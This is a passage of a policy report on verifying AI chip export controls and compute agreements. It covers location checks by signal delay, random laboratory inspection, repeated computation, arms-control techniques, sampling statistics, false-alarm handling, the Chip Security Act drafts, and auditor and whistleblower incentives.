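O'Gara and colleagues describe how to combine several landmarks by drawing a circle around each one and requiring the chip to be inside all of them. They also describe statistical methods that use past delays to estimate the chip's most likely location. These methods can be more precise, but they rely on how the network usually behaves, and the operator controls part of the network. A verifier could use the statistical estimate to decide where to send inspectors, but use only the circles to clear a chip.

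Some operators will not want to reveal exactly where their chips are. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG device could delay its replies so that they confirm only that it is in the permitted region.

A GPS receiver calculates its location from the signals that reach its antenna, so an operator who controls the antenna's surroundings could feed it false ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists protection against false GPS signals as an open question.

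### CSET's assessment

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The five were physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria.

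The report concludes that location checks would help enforce export controls at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise added that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

Estimates of the cost of location verification have risen. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's range is 39 to 500 landmarks. Even the highest of these cost estimates is far less than the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. But landmarks are only part of the expense, because someone must also update the chips, track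 where each one should be, and investigate those that don't respond.

CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare signal delay with physical inspections. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. That is a strong result for an export agency, though all the scenarios come from one model and share its assumptions. The result also concerns only chips in the wrong place, and a signal-delay check can't detect a chip that has been altered but not moved.

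The report says that the "significant shortcomings" of location checks have received too little attention. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, an article by Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, identifies several of them from CSET's analysis. Some chips under export control have no trusted execution environment to sign a reply. A chip can also lose its connection for innocent reasons. Designers must also decide where the signing takes place. Signing in ordinary software is cheapest and least secure, while dedicated hardware is most secure but doesn't help with chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

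Dalton mainly objects that location checks would make chips less safe by adding a network path to the part of the chip that protects secrets. This seems overstated, because GPUs that support attestation already sign fresh challenges that arrive over a network, and a timed challenge needs no access to customers' data. But new firmware in that part of the chip could contain mistakes, and the landmarks would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to disrupt the system. Outside experts should review both before a government makes location checks compulsory.

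CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. The second recommendation may be more useful than any improvement in timing, because showing that a chip is within 900 kilometres of Singapore matters only if someone has recorded that it belongs there.

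### NVIDIA's position on tracking

NVIDIA's public and private statements about tracking have differed. Newsroom America reports that Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that NVIDIA staff had said of the bill's requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster sponsors the bill and has a reason to present it as practical, so his account alone would be modest evidence.

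The Fleet Intelligence requirement that NVIDIA announced later that month supports Foster's account, though the company gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is also creating a compliance chief position that will report to Huang and the board.

A vendor can supply a tracking function that a customer with physical access to the chips could still defeat. Fleet Intelligence also falls short of CSET's recommendations, since NVIDIA runs the servers itself and the location feature depends on a software agent on the customer's machine. It should still help against careless smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an insecure check can give investigators an early sign of trouble.

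Congress may soon decide how much of this becomes law. Senators are considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As drafted, the Act would not necessarily require signal-delay checks. It would also accept site inspections or statements from the companies themselves, though those statements would not be independent checks.

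### Chips chosen at random

Unlike a signed report or a timed reply, a physical inspection can examine the silicon itself. The inspector chooses some chips and takes them to a laboratory that the verifier controls. In an inspection by post, which CSET found insecure, the operator chooses and sends the chips, so it can send a good one every time.

The verifier could arrange the inspection like this:

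1. The operator submits a list of all its chips, and the verifier compares it with the vendor's production records.
2. The two sides draw chips from the list at random.
3. An inspector arrives at short notice and watches technicians remove the chosen chips.
4. The inspector checks each chip's identity, seals it in a container and takes it to the laboratory. The operator receives a replacement.
5. The laboratory compares the chips with the approved design. It may X-ray all of them and cut up a few.

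The operator may suspect the verifier of picking chips that hold valuable secrets, and the verifier won't accept the operator's choice, so both should take part in the draw. With a fleet of 10,000 chips, each side writes down a number from 1 to 10,000 and seals it in an envelope before seeing the other's. They then open the envelopes, add the numbers, and subtract 10,000 if the total exceeds 10,000. For example, 7,312 and 5,940 add up to 13,252, so the inspector takes chip 3,252. As long as one side chose at random and kept its number secret, the other could not have influenced the result.

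Making audits unannounced matters as much as selecting chips at random. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" on-site audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that operators could prepare for audits they see coming. The objection is sound, because the alleged staging in the Super Micro case would have taken time to prepare. However, Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the word "periodic" doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from adding surprise visits. Video inspections are even weaker because they are easier to stage than visits, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which recommends sending inspectors when signal-delay checks show something odd.

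Inspection depends on three assumptions. The first is that the list of chips is complete, because inspectors can't select a chip that isn't on it. The second is that the laboratory has a trustworthy design to compare the chips with. If someone altered the whole production run, comparing them with spare chips from the same factory won't reveal the change, because the spares will contain it too. The third is that the laboratory can notice a change among billions of transistors. Examiners would probably find a missing sensor or a cut connection quickly, but could overlook a small change deep in the circuits.

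The method is also expensive. If a chip costs $30,000 and examination destroys it, 300 examinations cost $9 million in chips alone. A verifier could save money by examining most chips in a way that leaves them usable. It would have to build such a programme largely from scratch, but no step requires a new invention.

### Repeating declared computations

An operator may hold unaltered chips in the right place and still lie about what the chips computed. The verifier can check the operator's claims by redoing some of the computation. Computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this check for AI training in 2023, and the logging system that Petrie and Aarne describe would supply the necessary records.

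Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps. The operator divides the run into segments and gives the verifier a digest of the weights at the start and end of each one. The verifier then chooses some segments at random, and the operator hands over the starting weights, code and data for those segments. The verifier repeats the work on other chips to see whether it produces the declared result. The verifier must choose the segments after receiving the digests, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could do honest work for those segments only.

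Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the operator has lied about 1 percent of them. Repeating about 300 segments would take roughly 3 percent of the original run's computation and have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it falls to 3 percent. The method is therefore much better at exposing a run that is mostly invented than at finding one short false stretch.

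Exact repetition is difficult because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so an honest run may not repeat exactly. The verifier can require software that keeps the order the same, which may slow training, or accept small differences, which leaves a little room for dishonesty.

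The operator will also worry about its secrets, as the verifier needs real weights and training data. The repetition could take place in a small data centre that has no outside connection and is guarded by both sides. A neutral third party could also repeat the work, though a frontier developer may be reluctant to trust anyone with its best model.

This check covers only declared work, so the verifier would still need power and network measurements to show that the declared work accounts for all the site's capacity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* includes the question of how to verify the use of computing power without trusted execution environments. Repeated computation is so far only a partial answer.

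### Practice from arms control

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades in buildings that belong to the people they are checking, and they rely heavily on seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over a wire and has random marks inside. The agency photographs the marks before the seal is used. Inspectors later remove the seal, take it back to headquarters and compare it with the photograph. The host therefore has no part in the examination and can't substitute a new seal without copying the marks.

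Seals are cheap and ready to use, and they would suit AI hardware in storage or in enclosures that rarely need repair. But a seal can show only that a container has stayed closed since someone sealed it, so the inspector must know what was inside at the time. Inspectors also won't learn that a seal has been broken until their next visit.

Measuring equipment creates a more awkward problem. Treaty inspectors might want to measure a warhead's radiation, but the host won't let them see the full reading because it could reveal the weapon's design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement and displays only a yes or a no. The host fears the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear it will always display yes. Both sides have to examine it, and neither wants to rely on equipment the other built.

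One answer is to make the device very simple. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype on a cheap single-board computer, designed to use as few components as possible. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton had already gone further with a device based on the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors. The processor is old enough that nobody could have altered it with a future treaty in mind, and examiners can see its parts with a microscope. An H100 has more than ten million times as many transistors, so joint examination is much more practical for landmarks, power meters and perhaps simple guarantee processors than for the AI chips themselves.

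The two sides can also randomly divide identical devices between use and examination. Suppose the host supplies ten power meters, and the inspector picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If the host altered one meter, the inspector has a 10 percent chance of installing it. If the host altered two or more, at least one will be among the nine taken apart. Assuming that the examination can find the alteration, the host has at most a 10 percent chance of getting an altered meter installed undetected.

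Taking a device apart may not reveal a change in its software or settings. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing how the whole device behaves, by giving it many random inputs (fuzz testing) and comparing its responses with those of a trusted copy (differential testing). The inputs are physical, so they test the sensor, electronics and software together. The paper notes that checking the source code can miss changes in firmware, outside software libraries or settings. Auditors of AI services worry about much the same gaps. Random inputs are good at exposing an alteration that often affects the device's behaviour, but less good at finding one that rarely does.

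### Watching a room from a distance

A verifier may also want to check that nobody has moved anything since the last visit. Tobisch (2023), in *Monitoring nuclear disarmament compliance*, argues that neither cameras nor physical inspections meet the security and privacy requirements of a weapons store. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, tested radio waves instead.

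One antenna sends radio waves into the room and another records what comes back from the walls and contents. Moving an object changes the pattern. The host could simply play back an old recording, so the researchers added 20 mirrors that motors can turn, each setting of which produces a different pattern. The check then has two stages:

1. Inspectors visit once, satisfy themselves about the contents, and record the patterns for many random mirror settings. They take this record home and keep it secret.
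2. Later, the verifier sends the host one of those settings. The host turns the mirrors, measures the pattern and sends it back. If it matches the record, the room is unchanged.

The team tested this in a shipping container with movable barrels and could detect a barrel moving by a few millimetres. Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer* explains that one state could monitor another's store this way without keeping anyone on site. The verifier shouldn't reuse a setting. A host with long access to the room might learn to predict the patterns, so the researchers suggest adding more mirrors.

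This method is attractive for AI hardware because the verifier doesn't depend on any secret inside the stored objects. It would work even on boxed servers, which can't answer an attestation request. But it would not have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case if they were already in the room at the first visit, so an inspector would need to plug in a sample of the servers before recording the patterns.

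The method would be far more difficult to use in a working data hall, where technicians replace parts and move cables every day. Each change would alter the pattern, so the sensitivity to a few millimetres that helps in a locked store would produce constant alarms. The paper names data centres as a possible use, but for now the method is a promising demonstration for sealed rooms and perhaps sealed racks.

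### How many chips to examine

Nobody can send every chip to a laboratory, so the verifier has to decide how many are enough. Let f be the share of the fleet that the operator has altered, s the sensitivity of the examination, and n the number of chips that the verifier examines. A randomly chosen chip has a chance f of being altered, and the examination flags an altered chip with a chance s. Each examination therefore finds an altered chip with a chance of s × f, and misses with a chance of 1 − s × f. If the examinations are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is that number multiplied by itself n times:

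- chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s × f)^n

The table shows roughly how many chips the verifier must examine for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is altered.

| Share of chips altered (f) | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 118 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 298 | 598 | 2,994 | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 5,990 | 29,956 | No number is enough |

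A good shortcut is to divide 3 by s × f. With 1 percent of chips altered and a perfect examination, that gives 300.

The number of chips to examine hardly depends on the size of the fleet. The formula assumes the verifier puts each chip back before drawing the next. Without replacement, a verifier needs about 294 chips from a fleet of 10,000 and about 298 from a fleet of a million. A rule such as "examine 1 percent of chips" therefore works poorly. It would require 100 examinations in the smaller fleet, too few for a 95 percent chance of detection, and 10,000 in the larger, many more than necessary.

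The verifier should set f to the smallest share of altered chips that could do harm. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 chips, about 30 chips, or 0.3 percent, could reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty within a year. Finding alteration that rare takes nearly 1,000 examinations, even if s is 1. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 30 chips make up only 0.03 percent, and finding alteration takes about 10,000 examinations. Laboratory examination can discourage large-scale alteration at a reasonable cost, but it probably can't find 30 altered chips in a very large fleet.

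### A better test or more tests

The formula seems to make sensitivity and the number of examinations interchangeable. With 1 percent of chips altered, 298 examinations at a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 78 percent chance of finding an altered chip. The verifier can raise this to 95 percent by doubling either the number of examinations or the sensitivity, so it could choose whichever costs less. Suppose a quick examination costs $200 and catches one altered chip in ten, while a thorough one costs $5,000 and catches nine in ten. For a 95 percent chance, the verifier needs 2,994 quick examinations, at a cost of about $600,000, or about 331 thorough ones, at nearly $1.7 million.

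That calculation is valid only if each examination succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that an examination always detects one kind of alteration and never detects another, and that the verifier thinks the operator is equally likely to have used either. The average sensitivity is 0.5, so the formula gives 598 examinations for 95 percent detection. But if the operator used the second kind, all 598 will miss it. The true chance of detection is therefore about 50 percent, even if the verifier examines the whole fleet.

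An operator will probably alter all its chips the same way, since developing a second method costs more. It may also know what the examination looks for. A test that misses the alteration on one chip is therefore likely to miss it on the others, so the verifier should get a better test before examining more chips. Examining more chips becomes worthwhile once there is evidence that the test can detect the alterations that matter.

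A blind trial can provide that evidence. An independent team alters some chips, mixes them with unaltered ones and sends them all to the laboratory without saying which is which. If the laboratory finds all of 30 altered chips, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that its sensitivity to alterations of that kind is above 90 percent. If it finds none of them, its sensitivity is almost certainly below 10 percent, and the verifier can avoid spending millions on a test that doesn't work. The result applies only to the kinds of alteration the team tried, so the verifier would learn more from a second team with different skills than from another 30 chips altered by the first.

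### Checks that share a weakness

Combining different checks is often cheaper than perfecting one. Suppose attestation and a signal-delay check each miss 10 percent of dishonest operators. If the misses are independent, only 1 percent escape both.

These two checks are not independent, because both rely on the attestation key. Tee and Happel say they studied fingerprints because someone could extract the key, and Petrie and colleagues say that stronger protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. Suppose each check misses 10 percent of dishonest operators, including 8 percent who use a copied key. Then at least 8 percent escape both checks, rather than the 1 percent who would escape if the checks were independent. The second check therefore adds very little against the most capable operators, although it still helps find untampered chips that thieves have moved.

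The table shows what each check relies on. A verifier can use it to choose checks that are unlikely to fail together.

| Check | Needs the key to stay in the chip | Needs a complete list of chips or work | Needs access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signal delay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laboratory examination of random chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated computation | Only if the chip signs the logs | Yes | No |
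| Electricity meter for the whole building | No | No | Yes |
| Radio monitoring of a sealed room | No | No | Yes, at the start |

Signal delay would be a cheap addition for an export agency that already has attestation, because it checks a chip's location, which attestation does not. But if the agency's main fear is a copied key, it should next buy laboratory examinations or a building meter. The "FlexHEG" entry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests instead that chips with strong enough protection would make location checks unnecessary. Without those checks, however, the verifier would rely on one enclosure for everything.

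The column for complete lists has the most "Yes" entries, and better laboratories and faster landmarks help least there. If an operator keeps 100 altered chips off the list, f is zero among the listed chips, and the verifier could examine every one of them and find nothing wrong. Comparing the list with production and sales records costs much less than 300 laboratory examinations, so a verifier should do that before paying for a better test or more tests.

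## Decide what to do when a check fails or goes unanswered

Even well-chosen checks need somebody to act on the results. Buncefield's operations manager did not know how often the petrol gauge was failing, and Malta's billing company had no unit to look for meter fraud. A verifier should decide how to respond to a failed check before running any checks, partly because most failures will come from honest operators.

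### Most flagged chips are unaltered

Suppose that someone has altered 20 chips in a fleet of 100,000. A remote check flags 80 percent of altered chips and 0.1 percent of unaltered ones:

- altered chips flagged: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- unaltered chips flagged: 99,980 × 0.001 = about 100
- chance that a flagged chip is altered: 16 ÷ 116 = about 14 percent

Even at a rate of one false alarm per thousand chips, about six in every seven flagged chips are unaltered, because unaltered chips outnumber altered ones by about 5,000 to one.

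Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity check daily, so 100 false alarms a day would come to 36,500 a year. If the false alarms are random, the verifier could cut them to about 36 a year by requiring a chip to fail on two days in a row. But if NVIDIA published a wrong expected value for some firmware version, the same unaltered chips would fail every day, and repeating the check would not help.

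A different kind of check helps much more. Suppose an inspector X-rays the 116 flagged chips, and the X-rays also flag 80 percent of altered chips but only 1 percent of unaltered ones. The table shows what the verifier would then know.

| Result | Altered chips | Unaltered chips | Chance that a chip is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the remote check | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Failed both, if false alarms are unrelated | 12.8 | 1 | 93% |
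| Failed both, if half the false alarms have a shared cause | 12.8 | 50.5 | 20% |
| Failed the remote check, passed the X-ray (unrelated false alarms) | 3.2 | 99 | 3% |

An unrecorded but legitimate repair could be such a shared cause, because it might change both the chip's measurements and its appearance. The last row shows why a chip shouldn't be cleared too quickly, since three percent is low but still more than 150 times the rate in the whole fleet.

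The verifier can also learn from where the flagged chips are. If the fleet is spread evenly over 50 sites, each should have about two false alarms. Chance alone would almost never produce 18 flagged chips at one site, so inspectors should go there first, although the cause could be a botched firmware update rather than tampering.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip that doesn't answer a check has neither passed nor failed. It may be broken, disconnected, boxed in a warehouse or hidden in another country. If the verifier counts a missing answer as a pass, a dishonest operator will keep a chip from answering rather than let it fail. But a verifier that treats every missing answer as proof of cheating will regularly accuse honest operators.

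Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training 220 times over 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day. If each fault put a chip out of use for a week, about 175 chips would be unable to answer checks at any time. This estimate is probably too high for broken hardware, because many faults need only a restart, but it leaves out network failures and planned maintenance.

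If the operator had also hidden 20 chips, they would make up about 10 percent of the 195 chips that didn't respond. The verifier can narrow the search by asking for the broken chips, since an honest operator can produce them. If the operator hands over 170, only 25 remain unexplained, and 20 of those are the hidden ones. A laboratory should confirm each returned chip's identity, because people in the Super Micro case allegedly moved serial-number labels.

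### Four responses and their costs

| Response | What it achieves | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Gives the operator time to repair or reconnect the chip | Almost none |
| Inspection | Shows whether the chip is there and perhaps whether it is altered | Staff time, and a chip out of use |
| Withholding the operating licence | Slows or stops the chip | Lost work, including on other chips that depend on it |
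| Revoking the attestation certificate | Stops verifiers from accepting the chip's reports | Loss of customers who require attestation |

The grace period should depend on how many chips have stopped responding. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 100 chips need about 116 days to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 chips need 12 days, and 10,000 need just over one day. A month is therefore reasonable for a handful of chips but far too long for a whole data hall. Smugglers can ship chips abroad within days, so for an export agency, a long grace period mainly means that investigators start with older evidence.

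Withholding an operating licence would be the most direct response, but it requires an off-switch that nobody has yet built into a whole AI chip. Withholding a licence is easy to reverse, because the controller can issue a new one once the operator has explained the failure.

Revoking a chip's certificate is possible now, but it hurts honest companies more than smugglers. A revoked chip keeps computing but fails attestation, so an honest cloud company may lose customers who check, whereas a smuggler's customers probably don't. Revocation makes most sense when the verifier believes someone has copied a chip's key, because signatures made with the copy will then be rejected. RFC 5280, the usual internet standard for certificates, also allows a temporary "hold", which suits a chip still under investigation.

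A simple calculation can match the response to the evidence. Let C be the cost of acting against an unaltered chip, and B the benefit of acting against an altered one. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the chip is altered exceeds:

- C ÷ (B + C)

If B is $50,000 and an unnecessary inspection costs $1,000, inspection is worthwhile when the probability of tampering exceeds about 2 percent. If a mistaken revocation costs $30,000, the verifier should revoke a chip's certificate only above about 38 percent. It should therefore inspect a chip that fails the remote check (14 percent) or doesn't respond (10 percent), but revoke a certificate only when a chip fails two checks with unrelated errors (93 percent). It should even reinspect chips that passed the X-ray, perhaps using another method.

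The operator should know these rules in advance. An honest operator can then keep spare chips and good repair records, and a dishonest one can't negotiate a new grace period each time.

### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

American exporters may soon be legally required to report some of these results. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The table compares the two versions.

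| | Senate text, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What triggers a report | "Credible information" of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip |
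| Time to investigate first | None; reports must be prompt | A "reasonable time" to verify or repair |
| Whether Commerce must require reports | Yes | No; its final rule "may" do so |

Under the 2025 text, a chip that stops answering would probably not trigger a report on its own, because silence doesn't specifically indicate smuggling or tampering. The text also gives sellers a reason not to investigate, since a seller who never does is unlikely to obtain credible information. The 2026 wording is much better on both points because it treats a missing confirmation as something to explain, and it allows time for legitimate repairs.

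That repair time could keep the number of reports manageable. At the rate in Meta's report, 100,000 chips would have about 9,000 hardware faults a year. If exporters had to report each one immediately, officials would be overwhelmed. If operators resolved 95 percent within the time allowed, exporters would report only about 450 a year, which a small office could investigate.

But the word "may" weakens the amendment considerably, because it would let Commerce issue a final rule that requires no reports. Commerce would also influence how strong the main requirement is. A committee version from March, which Rehman quotes, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress.

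Neither version specifies what officials should do after receiving a report. Both let Commerce verify a chip's location and owner and keep a register of chips, but neither requires an inspection or sets a deadline for one. The 2025 text called for a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have included disabling them. The amendment drops that study, along with one on verifying what chips compute. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not ban Commerce from requiring one.

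Both versions call for an estimate of the expected cost of tampering with chips at scale, which is very useful because it largely determines whether cheating is worthwhile. Commerce could put sensitive details in a classified annex and still publish a rough range.

### The bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the final package, including the Chip Security Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Political Wire, quoting Politico, says only that he signalled support.

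On 4 December the Act was close to passing, but it was not yet law and Congress had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The reporting clause could still change, so anyone who plans to rely on it should check whether the final wording is "shall" or "may".

Supporters argue that companies can't police their own sales. At the 3 December hearing with Huang, Scott asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The 2025 text also suggests that exporters could benefit, because better tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to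 allies.

Opponents worry about the burden on American companies. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for a defence bill that does not harm the AI chip industry. The amendment partly addresses this concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they strain American competitiveness too much, as long as it sends Congress a detailed analysis 30 days beforehand. China objects for other reasons, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports its July reaction to the plan to add the three bills.

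Stanciuc reports that NVIDIA will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence and will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. The argument about cost is still open because it depends on how many false alarms exporters would have to investigate, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for a large fleet.

Rehman, by contrast, complains that the deadlines are too long. Under the amendment, Commerce could take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them. Four years is most of the five-year service life of many AI chips. Rehman notes that these are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

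### Who runs the chips and who tests them

Even when a law requires a report, the people who write it decide whether to tell the truth. The most basic precaution is to separate the people who run the chips from those who test them. The operator should not choose the testers, and testers should not answer to the data centre's manager or lose a bonus when a chip fails.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution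 just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited polluted less.

This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the factories at random and measured the pollution themselves. But they changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. A chip verifier should copy all of these changes, including the repeated measurements.

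Control of signing keys needs a similar separation. Under two-person control, nobody can use a key alone. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, uses a stricter version for one of its most important keys. At least three of seven outside volunteers must attend to unlock the device that holds the key, and ICANN publishes a video of each session. A chip vendor could do the same when it certifies a batch of attestation keys. The key holders should work for different organisations, because two colleagues with the same manager may both obey an improper order.

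### Staff who report

Employees can reveal what the test records don't show, as Harold Hartman did at Three Mile Island. Two large studies indicate roughly how often this happens.

*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analysed 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers against their own organisations. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, and about half of those tips came from employees. External audits exposed 3 percent.

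A falsified chip test would usually benefit the employer, so a study of corporate fraud is more relevant. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7 percent.

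Both studies show that insiders are an important source of fraud reports. But they include only frauds that somebody exposed, so they don't show what share of all fraud insiders report.

Dyck and colleagues also found good evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Employees who report also need protection, because in 82 percent of cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate Senate bill from 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fine.

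The chance of a report also depends on how many people know about the deception. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 5 percent with five people and 63 percent with 100. Inspections that take many people to fake therefore help even when they don't detect the fraud. The Super Micro staging allegedly needed about 100 people, though many may not have known what they were helping to do.

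Rewards for reporting violations will work less well when the violator is a state. A technician at a government laboratory who reports a treaty violation may face prison, and money is little use without a safe place to go. A treaty could require members to let inspectors interview staff in private, and other members could offer asylum. A verifier should treat a tip, like a failed check, as a reason to investigate and not as proof, because some tips will be mistaken or malicious.

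### Penalties

The 2026 amendment would make any breach of its rules a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. Criminal penalties under that law reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Even the maximum civil fine may not deter a smuggler. If the authorities catch one shipment in ten, the fine averages a fifth of the value of each shipment sent, so a smuggler with a higher profit margin still makes money. The threat of prison is probably a stronger deterrent for the individuals who sign false reports.

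Penalties should fall on falsified tests and concealed failures, not on failures that an operator reports promptly. At Three Mile Island, a bad test result could shut down the reactor, so staff had a reason to discard it. An AI operator that loses a week's work whenever it reports a faulty chip would have a similar reason to hide the fault. If a prompt report leads only to a repair period and an inspection, while a false report can lead to prosecution, most operators are better off reporting honestly.
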